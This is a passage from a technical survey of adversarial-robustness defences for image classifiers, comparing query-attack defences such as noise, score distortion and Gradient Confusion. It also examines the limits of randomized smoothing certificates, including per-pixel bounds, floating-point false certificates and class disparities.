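The result for l2-bounded perturbations has held up better. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim found 79.45%. The certified diffusion denoiser in front of a Wide-ResNet reached only 55.7% at the same radius, but stronger attacks within that radius cannot lower its certified accuracy.

Like the certified version, DiffPure needs no gradients, training queries or scores. Nie and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use.

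### Noise against attackers who probe

Attackers who can only query a model compare its scores on slightly different images. Some estimate a gradient from the differences, while others try random changes and keep those that reduce the correct class's lead. Both methods become unreliable if the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the attacker's changes.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, proposed adding a little random noise to every input. They tested this defence against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the attacker's changes.

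A short calculation shows why. Suppose the attacker changes each value by about μ in a random direction u, and the defender adds independent noise of standard deviation ν to each query. If the loss is nearly linear with gradient g, the attacker observes

$$\ell(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-\ell(x+\nu v_2)\;\approx\;\mu\,g^{T}u+\nu\,g^{T}(v_1-v_2),$$

where u, v₁ and v₂ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. The first term, which the attacker wants, has a typical size of μ‖g‖. The second is noise of typical size √2 ν‖g‖. If μ equals ν, the noise is 1.4 times as large as the signal. Averaging ten answers at each point reduces it to 0.45 times the signal, but takes ten times as many queries.

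Qin and colleagues also analysed attackers who adapt to the noise, and suggested fine-tuning the model on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise. A customer without access to the weights cannot do this fine-tuning.

Later tests have been less favourable. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, gave attackers 10,000 queries per image against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Square, a strong random-search attack, succeeded on 89.84% of images with noise at ν = 0.01. Doubling the noise reduced this to 79.02% but lowered the model's accuracy by 3.44 percentage points. In a separate test with 1,000 attack steps, averaging ten model outputs per step raised the success rate at ν = 0.01 from 57% to 83%.

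Noise this weak is also of little use for certification, since even 100,000 unanimous votes would give a radius of only 0.04.

### Scores that mislead the search

Another approach changes the returned scores instead of the input. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, alters the margin, which is the gap between the top two classes' scores, while almost always keeping the predicted label. Its linear version divides the range of margins into intervals. Within each interval, the returned margin rises as the true margin falls, so a change that helps the attacker appears to hurt. A later version uses a wavy curve, and neither version needs the model's parameters.

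An attacker who expects the reversal can compensate for it. *Dashed Line Defense* tested this with the Square attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 2,500 queries per image. The table gives a WideResNet-50's accuracy in per cent under the ordinary attack and under the most successful of four versions of it, three of which were adapted to possible defences.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary attack | Most successful attack |
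|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 95.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| AAA, linear | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 |
| AAA, wavy | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100 | 72.3 | 60.9 |

Dashtbani and colleagues independently broke the wavy version of AAA. With 10,000 queries, their adapted attack raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.80% to 81.42%. But successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, so AAA still made attacks slower.

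Dashed Line Defense replaces AAA's curve with one that jumps between two branches. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls on the upper branch but rises on the lower one. With the published settings, the defence reports a true margin of 3.0 as 3.9. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 2.4, the reported margin drops to 1.08 and the attacker keeps the change. But the defence reports every true margin between 0 and 2.4 as more than 1.08, so further progress looks like failure. Reversing the search does not reliably help, because the attacker cannot tell which branch a score came from.

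*Dashed Line Defense* also proves a limit on how often one standard attack can succeed, even with unlimited queries. The limit is 0.2% if no attack step can change the margin by more than a tenth of an interval. In the experiment, the attack succeeded on 28% of images, so the theorem's assumptions evidently did not hold for many of them. The theorem does not cover other attacks, so it is not a certificate.

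The most successful attack on Dashed Line Defense occasionally accepts changes that appear to set the attack back. It is generally weak, leaving even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy. The defence therefore forced the attacker to give up a much better method, but an attack designed for the defence's jumps might do more damage.

### Random scaling and calculated distortion

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the model's logits by a random positive number m, chosen anew for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the ratio between any two probabilities is raised to the power m. If a two-class model gives its top class a probability of 60%, the service reports 55% when m is 0.5 and 98% when m is 10. The attacker can't easily tell whether a score rose because of the change to the image or because of m.

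Dashtbani and colleagues reduced Square's success rate on the ResNet-18 from 100% to 59.85% with m between 0.5 and 10 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Extending the range of m to 1,000 reduced the rate to 43.05%. The defence was weaker against NES, a gradient-estimating attack, which still succeeded 73% of the time with the wider range.

They also tested attackers who average repeated answers. In tests limited to 1,000 attack steps, averaging ten answers raised the Square attack's success rate from 40% to 55% with the narrow range and from 36% to 43% with the wide one. They acknowledge that the defence has no certificate and that enough repeated queries could cancel out the randomness.

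Gradient Confusion avoids that weakness by using no randomness. For each input, it calculates scores that keep the same top label but imply a misleading gradient. The calculation requires the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, so only providers can use this defence.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that its defence reduced Square's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71% when the attack had 1,000 queries per image and limited the change to each pixel. On ImageNet, the defence reduced the rate against a vision transformer from 97.90% to 33.83%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.74%.

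The paper also tested two attacks meant to overcome defences, though neither was designed for Gradient Confusion. One averages ten answers to the same query, but Gradient Confusion returns the same answer each time, so the attack wastes nine tenths of its query budget. The other, the adapted attack that Dashtbani and colleagues used against AAA, is a more informative test and succeeded 30.12% of the time.

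The measured directions also suggest that the defence slows attackers without misdirecting them. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the altered scores ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. At 50 degrees, an attacker would misjudge about 28% of very small random changes, but any angle below 90 degrees still leads towards a successful attack.

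### How the tests compare

| Defence | Queries allowed per image | Attackers aware of the defence | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input noise | 2,500 and 10,000 in later tests | Yes, including averaging | Control of the input |
| AAA | 2,500 and 10,000 in later tests | Yes, with large losses | Scores |
| Dashed Line Defense | 2,500 | Yes, three adapted attacks | Scores |
| Random Logit Scaling | 10,000 | Yes, averaging | Scores |
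| Gradient Confusion | 1,000 | Yes, but one of two tests was uninformative | Jacobians |

Attack success rates measured with different query budgets are not comparable. In the Gradient Confusion tests, Square used 1,000 queries and succeeded on 47.31% of CIFAR-10 images against Random Logit Scaling. In Dashtbani and colleagues' own tests, with 10,000 queries and the same range of m, it succeeded on 59.85%. The two groups used different copies of the ResNet-18, so the budget may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 30.71% success rate against Gradient Confusion could well rise with a larger budget.

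### What one query buys

An answer from any of these defences costs a hundredth as much in query fees as a smoothed prediction from 100 copies. The defences also lose little accuracy on ordinary inputs. Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion leave every predicted label unchanged, and random input noise usually lowers accuracy by between a fraction of a point and four points. By comparison, the certified diffusion denoiser lowered accuracy by about six points on ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

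These defences may be worth using for a service that mainly wants to make attacks slower and more expensive, but they make its scores less reliable. Random Logit Scaling raised the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Gradient Confusion moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes on ImageNet, more than any other defence in its comparison. That could be a serious problem for the hospital if its doctors act on the probabilities.

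Changing only the scores does nothing against attackers who use only labels, though these attackers usually need far more queries. It also does not stop an attacker who builds an adversarial example on an open model and transfers it to the defended one.

Suppose a marketplace gets scores from a public vision service and adds Dashed Line Defense before showing them to its sellers. A seller can open an account with that service and attack the unaltered model directly. Score defences are therefore mainly useful to the provider, or to a customer whose model nobody else can query.

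### When the customer needs the same gradients

Judging from how the methods work, these defences may also conflict with training a denoiser through queries, though none of these papers tests this. A customer training a denoiser uses RGE or CGE to estimate how the loss changes with the image, which is the same estimate an attacker makes, but uses it to lower the loss rather than raise it. A provider that hides this information from attackers therefore also hides it from the customer.

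Random input noise could make the direct method, ZO-DS, unworkable because its steps on CIFAR-10 are so short. By the linear calculation above, if the provider added noise with ν = 0.01, the noise in each difference would be about 157 times as large as the signal. Averaging it down to the size of the signal would take about 25,000 repeated queries at each point. Longer steps would help, as they would with rounded scores. An autoencoder might also help if a small change in its code produced a larger change in the image.

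Altered scores cause different errors. In Dashed Line Defense, a tiny change near a true margin of 3.0 can move the reported margin from 3.9 to 0.9. Dividing that jump by a step of 0.005 gives an apparent slope of 600. With Random Logit Scaling, two queries with the same image can return scores that differ by more than 40 percentage points. AAA's linear version could train the denoiser in the wrong direction. Gradient Confusion may be less harmful, because an estimate 50 degrees off still points partly in the right direction. But its error is systematic, so it would not average out during training.

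The provider might also mistake the customer for an attacker. *Dashed Line Defense* mentions systems that detect attacks from a user's past queries, and training ZO-AE-DS involves sending 193 nearly identical images for each gradient estimate. The provider could give the customer unaltered scores, but would have to trust the customer not to use them for an attack. Without unaltered scores, the customer can use a surrogate or a pretrained diffusion model.

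Certification should still work because it counts only labels. Defences that preserve the top label do not change these counts, and independent input noise can shrink the certified radius but does not invalidate the certificate.

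## What the certificates leave out

A certificate proves that a smoothed prediction stays the same for every perturbation smaller than the certified radius. A deployer usually also wants the prediction to be correct under any change a person would overlook, for every class and without long delays. The biggest shortfall is that the certified radius is too small to cover all such changes.

### What fits inside the radius

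A perturbation of l2 length R, spread evenly over d values, changes each value by R/√d. For R = 0.5, this is 2.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.33/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image. Many attack studies instead limit the l∞ distance, the largest change to any single value, often to 4/255 or 8/255. A certificate covers a change only if its radius is larger than the change's l2 length, which the table gives for several changes.

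| Change | CIFAR-10 image | 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| A square of about 1% of the image from black to white | 5.2 | 38.1 |

A radius of 0.5 does not cover turning one black pixel white. The largest radius in the ImageNet results for diffusion denoisers is 3.0, which corresponds to about 2/255 per value if spread evenly across the image. DensePure certified only 26% of images at that radius.

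A radius of 0.5 exceeds the average length of the perturbations in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet attacks, but an attacker can change an image by much more than that before a person would notice.

### Why smoothing gives weak per-pixel guarantees

In 2020, three groups proved that better noise could not enlarge the l∞ radius much. The simplest argument, from *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020), uses a classifier that sums all d values of the image and returns one class if the sum is below a threshold and another if it is above.

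Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so noise of standard deviation σ on each value gives the sum a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attacker's changes do not cancel. Raising every value by ε raises the sum by εd. If the noise is Gaussian and the top class has a share $p_A$ of the votes, the sum for the original image lies $\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ below the threshold. The attacker reaches the threshold when

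$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

which is the l2 radius divided by √d. For example, with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 13.9. A class with 97.7% of the votes is two standard deviations from the threshold, so raising each of the 3,072 values by 27.7/3,072, or 2.3/255, is enough. A certificate based on vote shares must hold for every classifier with those shares, including this one, so it cannot guarantee a larger l∞ radius.

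Kumar and colleagues proved a similar limit for any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across values. At σ = 0.25, when the top class gets 99% of the votes in a two-class problem, no such noise can certify an l∞ radius above 1.2/255 on a 224 by 224 image. Gaussian noise certifies 0.38/255, so other noise could improve on it by a factor of about three at most. Uniform noise is worse, because its l∞ limit shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d.

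*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) also allows noise that is correlated between pixels. Its proof starts from the fact that the noise must hide every change the attacker may make, since otherwise some classifier could detect the change and switch its answer. An attacker who changes each of an image's d values by ε moves the image a distance of ε√d, so the noise must vary by a comparable amount in that direction. There are many such perpendicular directions, and adding up the noise variance they require gives a total per pixel proportional to ε²d.

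If the top class wins 99% of the votes under Gaussian noise, certifying robustness to an l∞ change of 8/255 takes σ = 0.75 on CIFAR-10 but σ = 5.2 on a 224 by 224 image, about five times the range from black to white. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the l2 radius by √d gives close to the best l∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extended the limit to noise that varies from one input to another. They assume that the noise leaves any two sufficiently different images distinguishable. They call this mild, but under l∞ distance two images can count as very different even if they differ at only one pixel, and a classifier that recognises elephants does not need to tell such images apart.

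The number of pixels also matters less than the formulas imply. Suppose an image's width and height double, so that each pixel becomes four identical ones. Averaging each group of four halves the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice the σ. The l2 radius and √d both double, so the l∞ radius stays the same. Real high-resolution photographs contain some new detail and some redundancy, so a good denoiser can probably recover part of the loss, but the published results are still far from 8/255.

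At a fixed σ, larger images do not reduce the l2 radius, although *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound that seems to make it shrink with 1/√d as well. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ for any image size.

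### Ways around the limit

Yang and colleagues' limit applies to certificates that use only the label probabilities under one noise distribution, and they suggest collecting more information about the classifier. One existing method that does this was about 100 times slower. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses a bound on how fast the classifier's output can change, but a customer can't derive that bound from a closed model's labels.

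Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, offer an option that suits a customer better because it requires extra queries rather than access to the model's internals. They count votes under a second noise distribution and use both counts to rule out some of the worst-case classifiers. Under assumptions they describe as mild, they prove that the l2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would keep the l∞ radius constant as images grow. They report larger radii than existing methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

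*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects inputs into fewer dimensions before adding noise. Any part of an attack that the projection removes has no effect, whatever its size. But the certified radius is the same as before for attacks that change only the remaining features, so the method protects much more in some directions than in others.

### The prediction may be constant and wrong

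The certificate applies only to the smoothed system's answer, which is a vote over denoised copies of the image. If the customer sends urgent images straight to the original service to save time, the service's answers have no guarantee, even if the smoothed system could certify the same images.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Position*. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, but papers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, but for the wrong class. Suppose a seller changes a picture of a weapon by a distance of 3, and the smoothed system labels the result "umbrella" with a certified radius of 0.5. The certificate is valid, but the original picture lies far outside the certified ball.

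Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is reliable if the attacker is known to stay within the radius, but point out that a deployed system cannot check this. They suggest that the only reliable warning is a missing certificate, though even this is ambiguous because many unaltered images also fail to get one.

They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, because a published radius shows which nearby changes are not worth trying. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. A customer can easily do this by returning only the label and keeping the vote count private.

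To the argument that partial protection is better than none, Cullen and colleagues reply that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other defences. They call the likely result "security theater". This is a good reason to describe certificates carefully, but it does not refute the mathematics. Certified accuracy on a labelled test set already takes correctness into account, so the criticism applies mainly to individual certificates in daily use, where nobody knows the right label.

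### Patches, brightness and rotation

Other kinds of attack need their own certificates, and several exist. Yang and colleagues mention earlier certificates for changes to a few pixels and for changes limited in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness an attacker moves around the image and how far. Their own method covers changes limited in l1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Using uniform noise and classifiers trained on it, they certified 55% of ImageNet images at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0. A customer could use the same certificate, but would need a denoiser for uniform noise.

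*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) cites a certificate against patches, such as a sticker on a road sign. A patch certificate can use the same kind of counting as the certificate for masked text. Suppose the customer shows the model one vertical strip of the picture at a time, 20 pixels wide, starting at each of 224 positions and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 strips. Even if all 49 votes switch from the winner to the runner-up, the winner stays ahead if it led by more than 98 votes.

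This takes 224 queries. The certificate has no failure probability if the model always gives the same answer to the same image. But an ordinary closed model may not recognise much from a strip 20 pixels wide. The customer would need another network to fill in the rest of the image, much as a denoiser cleans a noisy one.

A brightness attack that adds the same number to every pixel value has only one dimension, and the customer can defend against it by randomising the brightness. The customer adds a random brightness shift with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each copy of the image and counts the votes. If 97.7% of the votes agree, the usual formula certifies any shift up to 0.4, or 102/255, provided that the attack does not cut off values at black or white. The ordinary l2 certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers a uniform shift of only 0.33/255 on a 224 by 224 image.

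Bhardwaj and colleagues cite certificates for geometric changes, including shifts in position. Rotation is harder to certify than a change in brightness, because rotating a picture means estimating values between pixels. Two small rotations therefore don't give exactly the same picture as one large rotation, and the proof has to allow for the difference. Separate certificates for two kinds of change also don't cover both changes made together. An attacker who rotates a picture and then adds a small perturbation may succeed even though neither change would have worked alone.

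None of these methods covers semantic changes in general. A seller could photograph a weapon from an unusual angle or partly cover it with a cloth. To prove anything about such changes, the customer would first need a mathematical description of every picture that still shows a weapon.

### When computer arithmetic breaks the proof

The theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so they round after each addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can produce false certificates.

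The simplest example is an image with a single value. When a computer adds noise to 210/255 and rounds the result, some floating-point numbers can never occur. A classifier can exploit this by subtracting 210/255 from the noisy value, adding it back, and checking whether the value has changed. In the test, the value never changed when the noise had been added to 210/255, but it stayed the same only 46% of the time when the noise had been added to 0.

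A classifier that returns class 1 when the numbers match therefore gets unanimous votes at 210/255. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9. But the smoothed classifier assigns the other class to 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The half-space proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of two nearby images, and rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein could find a second image, with each value at most 2/255 away, that rarely shared a noisy copy with the original. For at least half of the 3,072 values, adding noise to the original had at most a 99% chance of giving a result that was also possible for the second image. The chance that a whole noisy copy of the original was possible for both images was therefore at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million.

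They used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 images, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use the same trick to get fake certificates on a known test set. It would have more trouble deceiving customers who add the noise and run the denoiser themselves, because the closed model would then receive only denoised images, usually saved with 8-bit values.

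The published repair avoids adding floating-point noise altogether:

1. Store each pixel value as an integer from 0 to 255.
2. Treat rounding to the nearest integer as part of the base classifier.
3. Calculate the probability of each rounded noise value with high-precision arithmetic.
4. Draw 64-bit random integers and use these probabilities to convert them into integer noise.
5. Add the noise to the pixels, which is exact because both are integers.

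Noisy pixel values must be able to go well below 0 and well above 255. Voráček and Hein extended the range on each side by six times the distance from black to white, so almost no noise is clipped. This should also suit diffusion denoisers, which work badly on clipped noise.

For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the chance that any noise value is wrong is less than four in a million. In the single-value example, the repaired method correctly certified a radius of 0.6. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, so ordinary classifiers show no sign of large errors from rounding. Without the repair, however, nobody can rule out such errors.

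The repair takes almost no extra time if the defender draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image. Certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies took 8.67 seconds this way, compared with 8.65 seconds without the repair and 129 seconds with fresh noise for each image. Reuse is fine for a test set chosen in advance, although an unlucky draw may affect many certificates at once. It is riskier in daily use because the confidence bound requires noise that is independent of the image, and an attacker who learned the noise could choose an image to suit it.

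Voráček and Hein also point out that the base classifier's answers must not depend on earlier queries. A commercial service could break this rule by changing its answers after receiving many similar pictures from one account. This would affect the count much as a model update partway through would.

### Rounding and compression

A customer usually has to save each cleaned copy as an image file, and the service may compress or resize it. These steps happen after the noise is added, like the clipping and rounding in Microsoft's code, so they cannot invalidate the certificate. Heavy compression may remove detail and reduce the leading class's votes, but the customer will see this in the count.

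Processing an input before adding noise can invalidate the stated radius, because the certificate covers only changes to the processed input. Suppose a seller uploads a picture with 16-bit values and the customer rounds them to 8 bits before adding noise. If every value lies just below a rounding boundary, a tiny change to the upload can raise every rounded value by 1/255. On a 224 by 224 color image, this moves the rounded picture by a Euclidean distance of 1.52, even though the upload barely changed.

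The simplest solution is to add noise to the picture before any other processing. Some processing can safely come first if the customer can calculate how much it stretches distances. For example, averaging each block of two by two pixels at least halves the length of any perturbation, so a radius of 0.5 on the smaller picture guarantees a radius of at least 1.0 on the original. The drawback is that the smaller picture has fewer pixels over which a denoiser can average out the noise.

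Services may also reject some noisy copies. Counting each rejection as a vote against the winner is safe, but *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* proves a certificate that can be larger. It uses the full radius formula, with the winner's and runner-up's shares of all copies, including the rejected ones. Suppose a service labels 9% of the copies "cat" and 1% "dog", and rejects the other 90%. At σ = 0.25, these shares give a radius of 0.12 before allowing for sampling error, while counting the rejections against "cat" would give no certificate.

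### Some classes lose more than others

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) measured these differences on CIFAR-10, using classifiers trained on noisy images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the worst and best class, and the average certified radius of correctly classified images.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average radius when correct |
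|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 1.07 |

As the noise increases, the certified radii grow but the accuracy gap between classes doubles. In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.0, where accuracy on ships was still 68%.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to the shape of each class's region. Suppose the images that a classifier labels "cat" form a small region surrounded by images it labels "dog". Strong noise moves many copies of a cat image into the dog region, while most copies of a dog image stay there. The smoothed classifier's cat region therefore shrinks, and with enough noise it disappears. Training on noisy images does not necessarily prevent this.

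Without such training, the median class accuracy of an ImageNet classifier fell from 78% to 10% at σ = 0.25, while its best class still scored 82%. At σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier that also lacked this training scored 98% on one class and zero on more than three quarters of the classes, so it was evidently giving almost every image the same label.

These figures come from classifiers without a denoiser. A denoiser should reduce the gap by giving the classifier cleaner images, but may not eliminate it. When noise hides the original image, a denoiser tends to fill in whatever was common in its training data. The hospital's classifier could then lose more accuracy on a rare disease than on a common one, even if its average accuracy looks good.

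The customer can check this by measuring certified accuracy for each class, which requires a larger test set. With ten classes and 500 images, each class has only 50, and its estimated accuracy could be off by about 14 percentage points. If an important class does badly, the customer can reduce σ and accept smaller radii.

### Abstentions and delay

A smoothed classifier sometimes abstains, so the customer needs a plan for those images. Sending them to the undefended model would let an attacker bypass the smoothing by forcing a near tie in the votes. The customer can instead pay to query the model on more noisy copies of the image or ask a person to look at it, but an attacker could still create a lot of extra work by forcing near ties.

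The votes also take time. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured certification times of 39 milliseconds to 11.5 seconds on CIFAR-10, depending on the number of noisy copies. Cullen and colleagues reply that the copies are independent, so a defender can spread them over any number of processors. This works for someone who runs the model, but a customer is also limited by how many requests the service accepts. At 100 requests per second, a prediction from 100 copies takes one second and a certificate from 10,000 takes 100 seconds, however many processors the customer has.
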